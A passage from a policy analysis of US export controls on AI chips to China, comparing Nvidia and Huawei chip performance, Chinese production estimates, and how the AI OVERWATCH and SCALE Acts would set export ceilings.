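To work out how much the H200 decision changed, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the TPP, performance density and interconnect bandwidth of the chips in their dataset and compared them with the thresholds in the 2022 and 2025 rules. For each year, they divided the highest TPP available in the US by the highest TPP that Nvidia could export. In 2025 the chip with the highest TPP in the US was the B300, which they rated at 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, or 56,000 TPP. Dividing that by the H20's TPP gives the ratio of 23.6, and dividing it by the H200's gives 3.54.

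They found the same ratio of 3.54 for the original 2022 rule, because the H800, which that rule allowed, has the same TPP as the H200. By this measure, the H200 decision undid the 2023 tightening and left China with the access it would have had under the 2022 rule.

The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because they compare theoretical peak speeds, which chips can sustain only for a limited time before they get too hot. They also count the B300's extra FP4 speed in full. In FP8, the gap fell from about 15:1 to 2.3:1, and in TPP per dollar it fell from 5.16:1 to 2.57:1. The calculation leaves out memory and assumes that the controls work and that China can't get comparable chips elsewhere. The B300 is no longer the best US chip, so the gap is now wider than 3.54:1. If Nvidia's chips have kept to the trend, it is closer to 6:1.

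The FP8 figure helps explain where officials got "18 months". At the average rate of progress, a gap of 2.3 to 1 takes about 20 months to build up, while the TPP gap of 3.54 to 1 takes 31 months. Both descriptions of the H200 were reasonable in December 2025 but have become less accurate as the frontier has advanced.

McGuire worried that the government would raise the performance ceiling over time. He acknowledged that the rule contains no explicit sliding scale. But its logic is that China may buy older chips that are on sale in the US, in some proportion to American purchases (currently up to half), and that would also apply to Blackwell chips once they were old. He estimated that if BIS extended the formula to Nvidia's GB300 in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them, adding more than ten times as much computing power as it would install that year with domestic chips alone.

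President Trump's statements leave room for a ceiling that rises with each new generation of chips. He has repeatedly supported keeping both Blackwell and Rubin chips from China. When the Commerce Department restricted remote access in November 2026, he said of less advanced chips that "selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. If he means to hold back only those two generations, the ceiling is fixed, but if he means the latest two at any given time, Blackwell becomes exportable when Rubin's successor arrives, and the best permitted TPP rises by a factor of 3.5. BIS could make the change as quickly as it made the last one, since it can issue such rules without advance notice or public comment.

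Congress may soon prevent that. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April with senators from both parties. The bill would write the 21,000 TPP limit into law for older chips. It would also add a density limit of 21, slightly above the H200's density of about 19, to stop Nvidia from dividing a Blackwell into smaller pieces. Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026 would face the stricter 2023 thresholds, starting with 4,800 TPP. The B30A with slower FP4 and the Groq 3, which both fit under the current numerical limits, would therefore be illegal to export to China.

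On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the bill would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, long enough for the gap to double if the usual trend holds. H200s would still be eligible for licences, but the text as introduced would require BIS to deny all applications until the government had given Congress a strategy on AI competition with China.

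The bill's two-level design would make the real ceiling much lower once Nvidia stops making the H200, as it eventually will, because any replacement would have to meet the 4,800 limit. That limit is less than half of the 910C's TPP. BIS could revise the numbers, but only from two years after it submitted the strategy. Without a revision, a ceiling meant to hold steady would fall at about the time that Chinese chips were improving.

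### China's own best chip

The third option, which Moolenaar's August 2025 letter called a "rolling technical threshold", is a ceiling set no more than slightly above China's best mass-produced chip. BIS would set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and base them on a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies. The SCALE Act, a bill in Congress, would write a moving ceiling into law.

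He reasoned that if China can already make an equivalent chip, selling it one gives Chinese developers more computing power but no new level of performance. A better chip would raise that level, so he objected to selling even moderately better ones. He expected controls on chipmaking equipment to keep slowing Chinese factories. The ceiling would then rise slowly, and the gap between it and the best US chip would widen without BIS tightening the rule.

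AI Frontiers would allow no margin. Both it and Moolenaar exclude prototypes. Otherwise Huawei could raise the ceiling for every Chinese buyer by building a few very fast chips at great expense.

Neither the letter nor the commentary specifies how large a "marginal" improvement is, and whether anyone would buy the chips depends on its size. On the earlier rough figures for price and software, a chip that exactly matches the 910C is worth buying only if the buyer's risk premium is below about 5%. A 10% improvement raises that limit to about 16%, compared with 39% for the H200. US policy has reversed several times, so a premium above 16% seems likely. A strict version of this ceiling might therefore fail to keep Chinese developers on US platforms, which is the same problem its supporters see in a fixed level.

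Three things could make up for a small margin. Chinese factories can't meet demand, so many buyers can't get a Huawei chip, and the advantage in software and reliability may be much larger than 1.2 for training. Moolenaar counted on both of these. Nvidia could also cut its price. All three would help less as Huawei's output and software improved.

Nvidia has no chip between the H20 and the H200 in performance. A ceiling 10% above the 910C would be about 13,200 TPP. That rules out the H200 and leaves the H20, which has less than a fifth of that TPP. Nvidia would have to make a slower H200 just for China, and that chip would have no American sales to count towards the January rule's quota. Huawei can't use the most modern factories, so its chips need more silicon for the same speed. If BIS also limited performance density to Huawei's level, Nvidia would have to waste silicon to comply, as it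 did with the H20, and its chips would cost more to make relative to their performance.

Critics could also say that the policy rewards China for progress, since each better Huawei chip would allow Nvidia to sell China a better one. If Chinese chips improved faster than American ones, the gap between the ceiling and the US frontier would close. But it would close because of China's own chips, which Chinese companies could use even under a lower US ceiling. The ceiling would affect how many chips of that quality they had, which is a reason to limit the number exported. Moolenaar and AI Frontiers both pair the performance limit with a limit on aggregate compute.

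Moolenaar wanted the same performance limit to apply to chips that Chinese companies rent from US cloud providers, so that they could not get around the export limit by renting. The new data centre control in the November 2026 remote access rule instead depends on the total computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, with no maximum for each chip (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). A data centre could therefore give them access to about 200 B300s without reaching the 12 million TPP limit, although BIS would not let them buy any.

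The remaining difficulty is estimating D(t). BIS can look up the B300's specifications, but it has to estimate which Chinese chips are in volume production and how well they work. A ceiling based on China's best chip needs a new estimate every year, while a fixed level needs one only when someone sets or revises it. A 30% error would be enough to admit or exclude the H200.

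## Finding out what China can make in volume

To tie a ceiling to Chinese chips, BIS would have to know how good China's best chip is and whether Chinese companies make it in large numbers. Huawei publishes specifications for its Ascend chips, from which anyone can calculate TPP, but it does not publish production figures. Outside estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four.

### What Huawei has announced

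Huawei updated its plans at its annual conference in September 2026. The table uses the speeds listed in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* and assumes they are dense. The 910C supports neither FP8 nor FP4, so its estimated rating of 12,000 corresponds to an FP16 speed of about 750 trillion operations per second.

| Chip | Release | FP8 speed (trillion operations per second) | FP4 speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
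|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | first quarter of 2025 | none | none | 750 × 16 = 12,000 | 3.2 |
| 950PR | first quarter of 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | fourth quarter of 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | first quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 × 4 = 32,000 | 2.4 |

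The PR chips handle the first stage of inference, when the model processes a request. The DT chips generate answers and train models. David Wang, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced the 2027 launch dates, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is due three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned.

Both 950 chips have a TPP a third lower than the older 910C's. CFR suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful AI chips. Epoch AI points to the 950's smaller dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. The 950's two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, and Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to produce them. A single flaw can ruin a die, so a factory whose wafers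 have many flaws gets far more working chips by making small dies.

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of smartphone dies of 137 square millimetres work. By a rough calculation, the same rate of flaws would leave about 18% of the 910C's dies working, and 35% of the 950's. A standard wafer, the disc of silicon on which factories print chips, has room for roughly 80 of the 910C's dies or 140 of the 950's, which are smaller. It would yield about 14 good dies for the 910C, enough for 7 chips with a combined TPP of 84,000, or about 49 for the 950, enough for 24 chips with a combined TPP of 192,000. By designing a weaker chip, Huawei could more than double the computing power it gets from each wafer. A ceiling tied to the performance of China's best chip would not reflect that gain, and might even fall if Huawei switched to the weaker design.

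TPP also understates the 950's performance for some work. A developer who can train in FP8 gets 1,000 trillion operations per second from a 950, compared with 750 trillion in FP16 from a 910C.

Huawei doubled the FP4 speed it had announced for the 960PR a year earlier, which raises the chip's TPP from 16,000 to 32,000. But in FP8 the chip will be no faster than the 960DT, and about as fast as an H200. If BIS set its ceiling at China's highest TPP, the 960PR would raise that ceiling enough to allow exports of Nvidia's B30A, which has a TPP of about 30,000.

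A limit on memory bandwidth might not block exports of the B30A either. If BIS set each limit at the highest figure for any Chinese chip, it would combine the 960PR's TPP with the 960DT's bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes per second, and permit a chip better than any Huawei plans to sell in 2027. BIS could avoid this by comparing each US chip with one Chinese chip at a time and setting a separate limit on FP8 speed.

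Huawei expects its FP4 speeds to keep rising quickly. Its plans imply a TPP of 56,000 for the Ascend 970 in 2028 and 112,000 for the 980 in 2029, though it calls the 980's figures preliminary. TPP would then grow about 75% a year from the 910C's 12,000 in 2025, compared with the 62% long-run rate for Nvidia's FP16 speed and the 30% in the previous section's example. If only FP8 speed is counted for the newer chips, the growth is about 48% a year.

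The new roadmap also makes some forecasts out of date. CFR used Huawei's 2025 plans to predict that Nvidia's best chip would have 17 times the TPP of Huawei's best by late 2027. Since then, Huawei has raised its FP4 target, and Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's next step after Rubin, appears to have been delayed to 2028. Rubin performs 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second in training, so it would be 4.4 times as fast as the 960PR in FP4 and nearly 9 times as fast in FP8.

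### Announced and working performance

Sparse speeds can again distort comparisons of Huawei's chips with Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists the H200's FP8 speed as 4,000 trillion operations per second, a sparse figure that is twice the dense speed BIS would count. This makes Huawei's 960DT look half as fast as the H200, when the two are about equal.

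Chips also differ in how much of their rated speed they deliver. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as the H100, according to CFR, although its TPP is about 76% of the H100's. The H100 therefore does about 1.26 times as much useful work per unit of rated performance, close to the 1.2 in the earlier examples. A ceiling based on actual performance would start from about 9,500 TPP instead of 12,000.

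Much of the shortfall comes from faulty software, a weakness that Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds in Chinese chips generally. But software can improve after a chip goes on sale. Epoch AI cites measurements in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. The result of testing an Ascend chip would depend partly on the tester's choice of program and could be out of date within months.

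Huawei's software has already improved for inference. DeepSeek designed its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run well on Ascend chips, and Huawei's engineers reportedly worked on it before the launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. There is less evidence that the software has improved for training. Huawei says that tests of the 950DT have gone well and that many Chinese developers will start training on it in 2027.

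Huawei's clusters have so far been smaller than advertised. It announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the successor to CloudMatrix, as a system of up to 8,192 chips, but the one it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024. Huawei says the product is in large-scale commercial use but has not said how big its customers' systems are.

The smaller number matches one level of the design. Epoch AI explains that Huawei links 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in a full SuperPoD. Chips in the same rack have the fastest connections, while data for a distant chip has to cross shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into this network, but hasn't published figures showing how fast data can cross it. Until someone measures a full system, its total speed is a poor guide to what customers can do with it.

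### How analysts estimate production

Analysts work out how many chips Huawei could make from the supply of parts. A 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so its output is roughly:

finished chips = p × the smaller of (W × n × y / 2) and (S / 8)

W is the number of wafers that SMIC devotes to the chip, n is the number of dies per wafer, y is the share of dies that work, S is the number of memory stacks available, and p is the share of chips that survive final assembly. Analysts add any foreign-made dies to the first term.

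No one outside these companies knows W or y precisely. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study for SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A Wall Street Journal report put the advanced-chip capacity of all Chinese chipmakers at about 30,000 wafers a month in 2025, according to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. SMIC also makes smartphone processors on the same production lines, and Huawei is building factories of its own.

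In 2025, IFP collected estimates of the share of Ascend dies that work, which ranged from 5% to 20%, compared with a likely 60% to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* matches the upper estimate, reporting that one in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, work. If SMIC used 10,000 wafers a month for the 910C, it would produce enough working dies for 240,000 chips a year at a 5% success rate, or 960,000 at 20%.

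Memory is easier to trace, and Patel and colleagues believe it is what limits Huawei's output. Before US controls took full effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies imported 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Huawei also obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of the export rules. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, these would make 800,000 of the older, single-die 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs.

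Estimates of Chinese memory production depend heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI treats production forecasts for CXMT, China's largest memory maker, as the rate the company will reach by the end of the year, and allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of how many Ascend chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 by three quarters.

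### The dispute over 2025

In June 2025, the Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues called that figure far too low and estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. People familiar with Huawei's plans gave a figure of 300,000 to 400,000, according to CFR.

Some of the confusion comes from counting dies as chips. Huawei's projections for 2025 and 2026 included dies it had in stock, according to a Bloomberg report carried by IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' society. Each 910C uses two dies, so a million dies make at most 500,000 910Cs, and fewer if there is not enough memory. Patel and colleagues' figure of 805,000 counts finished chips. They thought SMIC could make enough dies for about 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, but expected many of the dies to go unused until more memory was available.

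CFR says SemiAnalysis estimated that only 200,000 to 300,000 chips would be finished in 2025. But in the SemiAnalysis text, Patel and colleagues forecast 250,000 to 300,000 chips for 2026, counting only those with Chinese-made memory. This affects how to read CFR's projections, because CFR treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as an aggressive case, double what it thought was the highest public estimate, when Patel and colleagues had already published almost the same number.

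CFR used that case to forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Its middle case assumes half as many chips, so the share starts just under 3% and falls to 1%. IFP collected five estimates for 2025, which put Huawei's output between 1% and 4% of American production. The ends of that range match the two sides of the dispute, since the lowest estimate is equivalent to 40,000 B300s, which have the same total TPP as 200,000 910Cs.

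Later evidence favours the higher count. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite the market-research firm IDC's figure of more than 300,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2025. That is well above the Commerce Department's figure for the whole year. Some of those chips may have been older models or stock from 2024, but Epoch AI also puts Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000. The two high estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

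### Estimates for 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026. The last column of the table shows this estimate in H100 equivalents, calculated from each chip's TPP.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM from earlier years | 430,000 | 326,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
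| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 866,000 |

Epoch AI's total for Huawei is 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the figure would be no more than 6%. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei would ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025.

These estimates are well above what analysts expected a year earlier. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading models, yet Huawei built the 950PR around it. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's output would be about 3.4% of American production, compared with IFP's forecast of 1% to 2%.

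Half of Epoch AI's count is a reported production target for the 950PR, so the count could still prove too high. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026, so the company would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million.

Huawei's revenue forecast offers another check on Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips. At the start of the year, a 950PR cost roughly 60,000 yuan ($9,000) and a 910C about 90,000 yuan ($13,500), according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's figure would bring in about $12.6 billion. Huawei expected only about $12 billion from all its AI processors in 2026, which leaves nothing for the 320,000 950DTs at more than $37,000 each. Large customers may get discounts, and the forecast predates the latest price rises, but 1.5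 million looks somewhat high.

Huawei also accounts for only part of Chinese production. By IDC's count, the next four Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, together had 19% of the market in the first half of 2026, compared with Huawei's 28%. Cambricon's 5% share works out to about 100,000 chips, far behind the pace it needs to reach its full-year target of 500,000.

A rule that ties the ceiling to Chinese chips has to define which chips count as Chinese. By October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and IFP thought it possible that China had not yet made any AI chips in volume from its own parts. If BIS ignored chips with foreign parts, the reference chip would be the 950PR, at 8,000 TPP, instead of the 910C. With a 10% margin, the ceiling would be 8,800 TPP instead of 13,200. The SCALE Act's production test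 would also need to specify whether chips with foreign parts count.

Even whether the 950PR uses HBM has to be inferred. Huawei calls the chip's memory a proprietary type of HBM and hasn't said who makes it. Epoch AI concluded that the memory is slower than HBM, partly because in an image that appears to show the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

### Who gains from a wrong estimate

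If the ceiling rose with China's best chip, Beijing could get better US chips for its AI companies by exaggerating what Huawei can make. A chipmaker can raise a chip's TPP fairly cheaply by adding FP4 speed, as the 960PR shows. But faster FP4 is also useful for inference, and there is no sign that Huawei had export rules in mind. Huawei would have mixed feelings about a higher ceiling, because it would face stronger American competitors. It also has more ordinary reasons to exaggerate, such as winning orders before a chip is ready. Investors reward high forecasts too. SMIC's shares rose more than 4% after Bloomberg reported Huawei's production plans.

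China could also understate its production, to avoid drawing attention to smuggled parts or to weaken the case for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that production capacity was the only real problem with Chinese chips, and Huawei has also said it has a shortage. Such statements might encourage the US to think its controls are working, but Huawei's prices are evidence that the shortage is real. By September 2026, Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, and buyers would not pay that much if it had large hidden stocks to sell.

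Nvidia benefits from high estimates of Huawei's strength because they support its case for selling better chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that US controls handed China's $50 billion market to Huawei and that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero. Huawei claimed to outsell Nvidia in China but gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report. IDC's count for the first half of 2026 contradicts both companies, showing Nvidia ahead with 678,000 chips and 34% of the market, though IDC did not say which Nvidia products it included or whether some were smuggled.

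US officials also have a stake in the answer. The Commerce Department gave its low estimate in June 2025, and a low estimate suggests that the controls are working. By December, concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor had helped persuade the administration to allow H200 sales. But readers can't always infer which policy an author wants from the estimate. Patel and colleagues produced the highest count for 2025 and used it to argue for stricter controls on memory.

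### Who could do the measuring

AI Frontiers objects to Moolenaar's plan for yearly intelligence assessments. It argues that spy agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial work, and that a yearly figure would make any mistake more damaging because the government would use it to approve or block a year's worth of orders. Chips approved by mistake would stay in use for several years after anyone corrected the error.

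The objection is weaker against a performance ceiling than against a cap based on China's total computing power. To set a performance ceiling, BIS needs to know only whether China makes a chip in large numbers. If "in volume" meant 200,000 chips a year, even the Commerce Department's low estimate for 2025 would have been about enough for the 910C to qualify, so the fourfold difference between estimates would have had little effect on the ceiling. A cap based on total computing power would have to use the disputed number.

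BIS could largely settle how good Chinese chips are by buying and testing them. Huawei's 950PR costs about $12,000. The independent laboratories that check H200s before export could measure the chip's speed, and a teardown could identify who made the dies and memory. The laboratories would need chips from ordinary customers, since Huawei could pick its best ones for a test. They should also use the software that Chinese developers use, and repeat the tests as that software improves.

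Production is harder to measure, and most of the people who do it best work outside the government. Analysts at SemiAnalysis traced foreign memory to China through the sales of two Asian distributors, and say they told US officials privately before publishing. BIS could pay several such firms for estimates, require them to disclose their clients and inputs, and ask the intelligence agencies to look for factories and stockpiles that commercial analysts can't see. AI Frontiers also favours combining intelligence with industry sources. It argues that officials should decide in advance which mistake they would rather make, and use cautious estimates if their main fear is selling China too much.

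A cautious rule would exclude prototypes and announced products and count a chip only after evidence of large deliveries, which would delay each rise in the ceiling. The 960DT, the first Huawei chip to match the H200's TPP, is due in early 2027, but shortages could keep volumes low for some time. In November 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expects a severe shortage of production capacity in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028 (Global Times, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

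## A moving ceiling written into a bill: the SCALE Act

On April 15, 2026, Moolenaar turned the "rolling technical threshold" from his 2025 letter into a bill, H.R. 8306, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or SCALE Act. The bill would make both aims of a ceiling national policy. The US would keep foreign adversaries reliant on American and allied AI hardware, partly by "crowding out their domestic markets", and would stop any of them from approaching parity in total AI hardware.

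The U.S. House discussion draft from the day before has the same operative wording. The introduced version adds a number and the names of two committees, Foreign Affairs and Intelligence. In both versions, the conditions for licences mistakenly refer to a ceiling in subsection (d), when the ceiling is in subsection (c).

The American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026*, lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced. A week after Moolenaar introduced it, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up 22 other measures, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It approved controls on chipmaking equipment by 36 votes to 8, and a study of how well the chip controls on China work by 43 to 0. In January the committee had voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by its chairman, Brian Mast,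 that would require licences for certain AI chips, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. That bill, which sets fixed limits, is now much closer to becoming law than the SCALE Act. The SCALE Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, but a later Congress or BIS could reuse its design.

### What the clauses require

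Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence would have to publish metrics for measuring the AI hardware of "entities of concern". These are mainly companies and governments in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The term also covers any company in which those countries' nationals hold more than 10%, so a French start-up with a Chinese founder could qualify.

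The metrics must include "total processing power" (presumably TPP), interconnect bandwidth and "memory capacity bandwidth". The last phrase mixes up memory capacity, which is how much data a chip's memory holds, with memory bandwidth, which is how fast the data move. The sponsor's summary, the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), lists "memory capacity". Moolenaar's letter had also asked for a limit on performance density, but the bill leaves it to BIS to add one.

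Within a year of enactment, and at least annually after that, the Secretary would set a ceiling of at most 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. Four rules govern it:

- A chip qualifies only if it is in "sustained serial production", at a volume that could meet at least 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern. Prototypes don't count.
- The chip's maker must fabricate it in China. Chips that a Chinese company designs but has made abroad don't count.
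- If no chip qualifies, BIS must refuse every application.
- The ceiling can't fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing that a specific security threat requires it.

For chips above the ceiling, BIS would apply a "policy of denial", which leaves less room for exceptions than a presumption of denial. The ceiling would also apply to chips that Chinese companies rent. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the November 2026 rule on remote access "an important step", but that rule still allows a data centre to rent out about 200 B300s. His bill could stop such rentals, but only if the Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security.

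The bill doesn't guarantee that BIS will approve any exports. The Secretary could set the ceiling below 110%, and a separate clause creates a presumption of denial once adversaries' total hardware would exceed 5% of America's. Exporters would also have to meet conditions that largely copy the January 2026 rule, such as certifying that a sale won't delay orders from US customers. The Institute for Progress estimates that when memory is scarce, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. An exporter might then be unable to certify truthfully that there would be no delay, even for a chip well below the ceiling.

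The rule that BIS must refuse everything applies only to products already on the control list, plus any that the Secretary adds. The H20 falls below the published thresholds, so the rule would not cover it unless the Secretary added it. If no Chinese chip qualified, the effective ceiling would drop to the existing control thresholds.

### The ceiling applied to real chips

The next table applies the 110% limit to Huawei's chips, assuming for now that each passes the production test. It uses the specifications from Tom's Hardware and treats "memory capacity bandwidth" as memory bandwidth.

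| Reference chip | TPP ceiling | Memory ceiling (TB/s) | H200 | B30A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 13,200 | 3.5 | refused | refused |
| 950DT | 8,800 | 4.4 | refused | refused |
| 960DT | 17,600 | 10.6 | eligible | refused |
| 960PR | 35,200 | 2.6 | refused | refused |
| Best Chinese figure for each property | 35,200 | 10.6 | eligible | eligible |

With the 910C as the reference, the H200 exceeds the TPP ceiling by a fifth. It also exceeds the memory limit and slightly exceeds the interconnect limit, with 900 gigabytes per second against 862. Even the H20 would fail on memory bandwidth if the Secretary added it to the list.

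If the 960DT set the ceiling, the H200 would qualify on all three properties. The B30A's TPP would still be too high, and the version with slower FP4, with a TPP of 18,000 or more, would be slightly over the limit.

The 960PR has twice the 960DT's TPP but produces a stricter ceiling because its memory is slow. A B30A would pass on TPP, but its memory would be too fast, as would the memory of the H200 and even the H100 from 2022. If the bill's phrase means memory capacity instead, the 960PR's 192 gigabytes would set the limit at 211, and both the H200, with 141, and the B30A, with about 144, would be eligible. The unclear wording could therefore determine whether Nvidia may sell China a Blackwell chip.

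The bill refers to the single "most capable" Chinese chip, which suggests that BIS should take all its limits from one chip. But it gives no method for ranking chips that lead on different properties. American chips can be hard to rank for the same reason. CFR points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, but the B30A has almost twice the TPP.

BIS might avoid choosing by taking the best Chinese figure for each property. A B200, with a TPP of 36,000 and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, would then need to be only about 2% slower to fit under the ceiling. It would still perform 4,400 trillion FP8 operations per second, 2.2 times as many as either 960 chip. Its memory bandwidth would be more than three times the 960PR's and not far below the 960DT's.

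The rule against lowering the ceiling could produce the same result even if BIS used one reference chip at a time. Suppose the 960DT set the first ceiling and the 960PR set the next. The TPP limit would rise from 17,600 to 35,200. The memory bandwidth limit would otherwise fall from 10.6 to 2.6 terabytes per second, but it would stay at 10.6 if the rule applied to each property separately. After two years the limits would match those in the table's last row, and the B30A would be eligible.

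Chipmakers benefit from a ceiling that can't fall, because a product that is legal when they design it should still be legal when they ship it. Without that rule, Huawei's move from the 910C to the weaker 950 would have cut the ceiling by a third. But the rule also makes an overestimate hard to correct. If BIS counted a Chinese chip that later turned out to be scarce, it could lower the ceiling only by identifying a specific security threat, and a counting error is not obviously one.

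Congress could rule out mixed limits by writing into the bill a chip-by-chip comparison that applies the 10% margin to every property of a single Chinese chip. Any protection against lower limits would then have to cover all of a reference chip's figures together.

### The 25% production test

Everything above assumes that a Chinese chip qualifies, which may rarely happen. Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. If yearly demand were 2 million chips, a Chinese chip model would qualify only if at least 500,000 were made a year. The Commerce Department estimated 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips of all kinds. By that estimate, no model would qualify and BIS would have to refuse all sales. Patel and colleagues estimated output of 653,000 910Cs, so the 910C would qualify and set the ceiling at 13,200 TPP.

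This dispute would not have mattered under a fixed requirement of 200,000 chips, but it is decisive under the 25% test. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports IDC's full-year count of about 812,000 Huawei chips of all models shipped in 2025, which supports the high estimate.

The bill doesn't specify whether to measure demand in chips or in computing power. Measured in computing power, a quarter of 2 million H200s equals about 660,000 910Cs, so even the high estimate would fall just short.

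Two million is also a low figure for demand. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, which would raise the requirement to 1 million. Huawei would have fallen short even if all its chips had been the same model. The next-largest Chinese supplier, T-Head, shipped 265,000. IDC's total may include many small inference cards, which would overstate demand for chips like the H200, but it leaves out unfilled orders.

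Huawei's output in 2026 is larger but divided among more models. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates with the two levels of demand.

| Product | Chips in 2026 | Share if demand is 2 million | Share if demand is 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 38% | 19% |
| 910C | 430,000 | 22% | 11% |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 16% | 8% |
| Both 950s together | 1,070,000 | 54% | 27% |
| All Huawei chips | 1,500,000 | 75% | 38% |

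If demand is 4 million, Huawei could supply more than a third of it without any of its chips qualifying. If demand is 2 million, only the 950PR qualifies, and its low TPP sets the ceiling at 8,800, even though Huawei also makes 430,000 of the more powerful 910C.

The two 950s use the same logic dies but different memory. If BIS counted them as one product, they would pass at either level of demand. The bill refers to an "individual item", which suggests counting them separately, but it doesn't define the term. Huawei also lists the 950DT with two sizes of memory, so BIS could divide the count further.

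Industry-wide forecasts suggest that it would be hard for any one model to pass. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese suppliers together will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei accounting for just over half. If demand is 4 million, a single model would have to make up nearly all of Huawei's shipments to pass.

The oddest result would come if China made every chip it needed but split production evenly among five models. Each would supply 20% of demand, so none would qualify, and BIS would have to refuse all American chips. Yet BIS could approve American chips if a much weaker Chinese industry made only one model, enough for 25% of demand. Huawei now plans a new generation every year, so in many years it will divide its output between an outgoing chip and its replacement.

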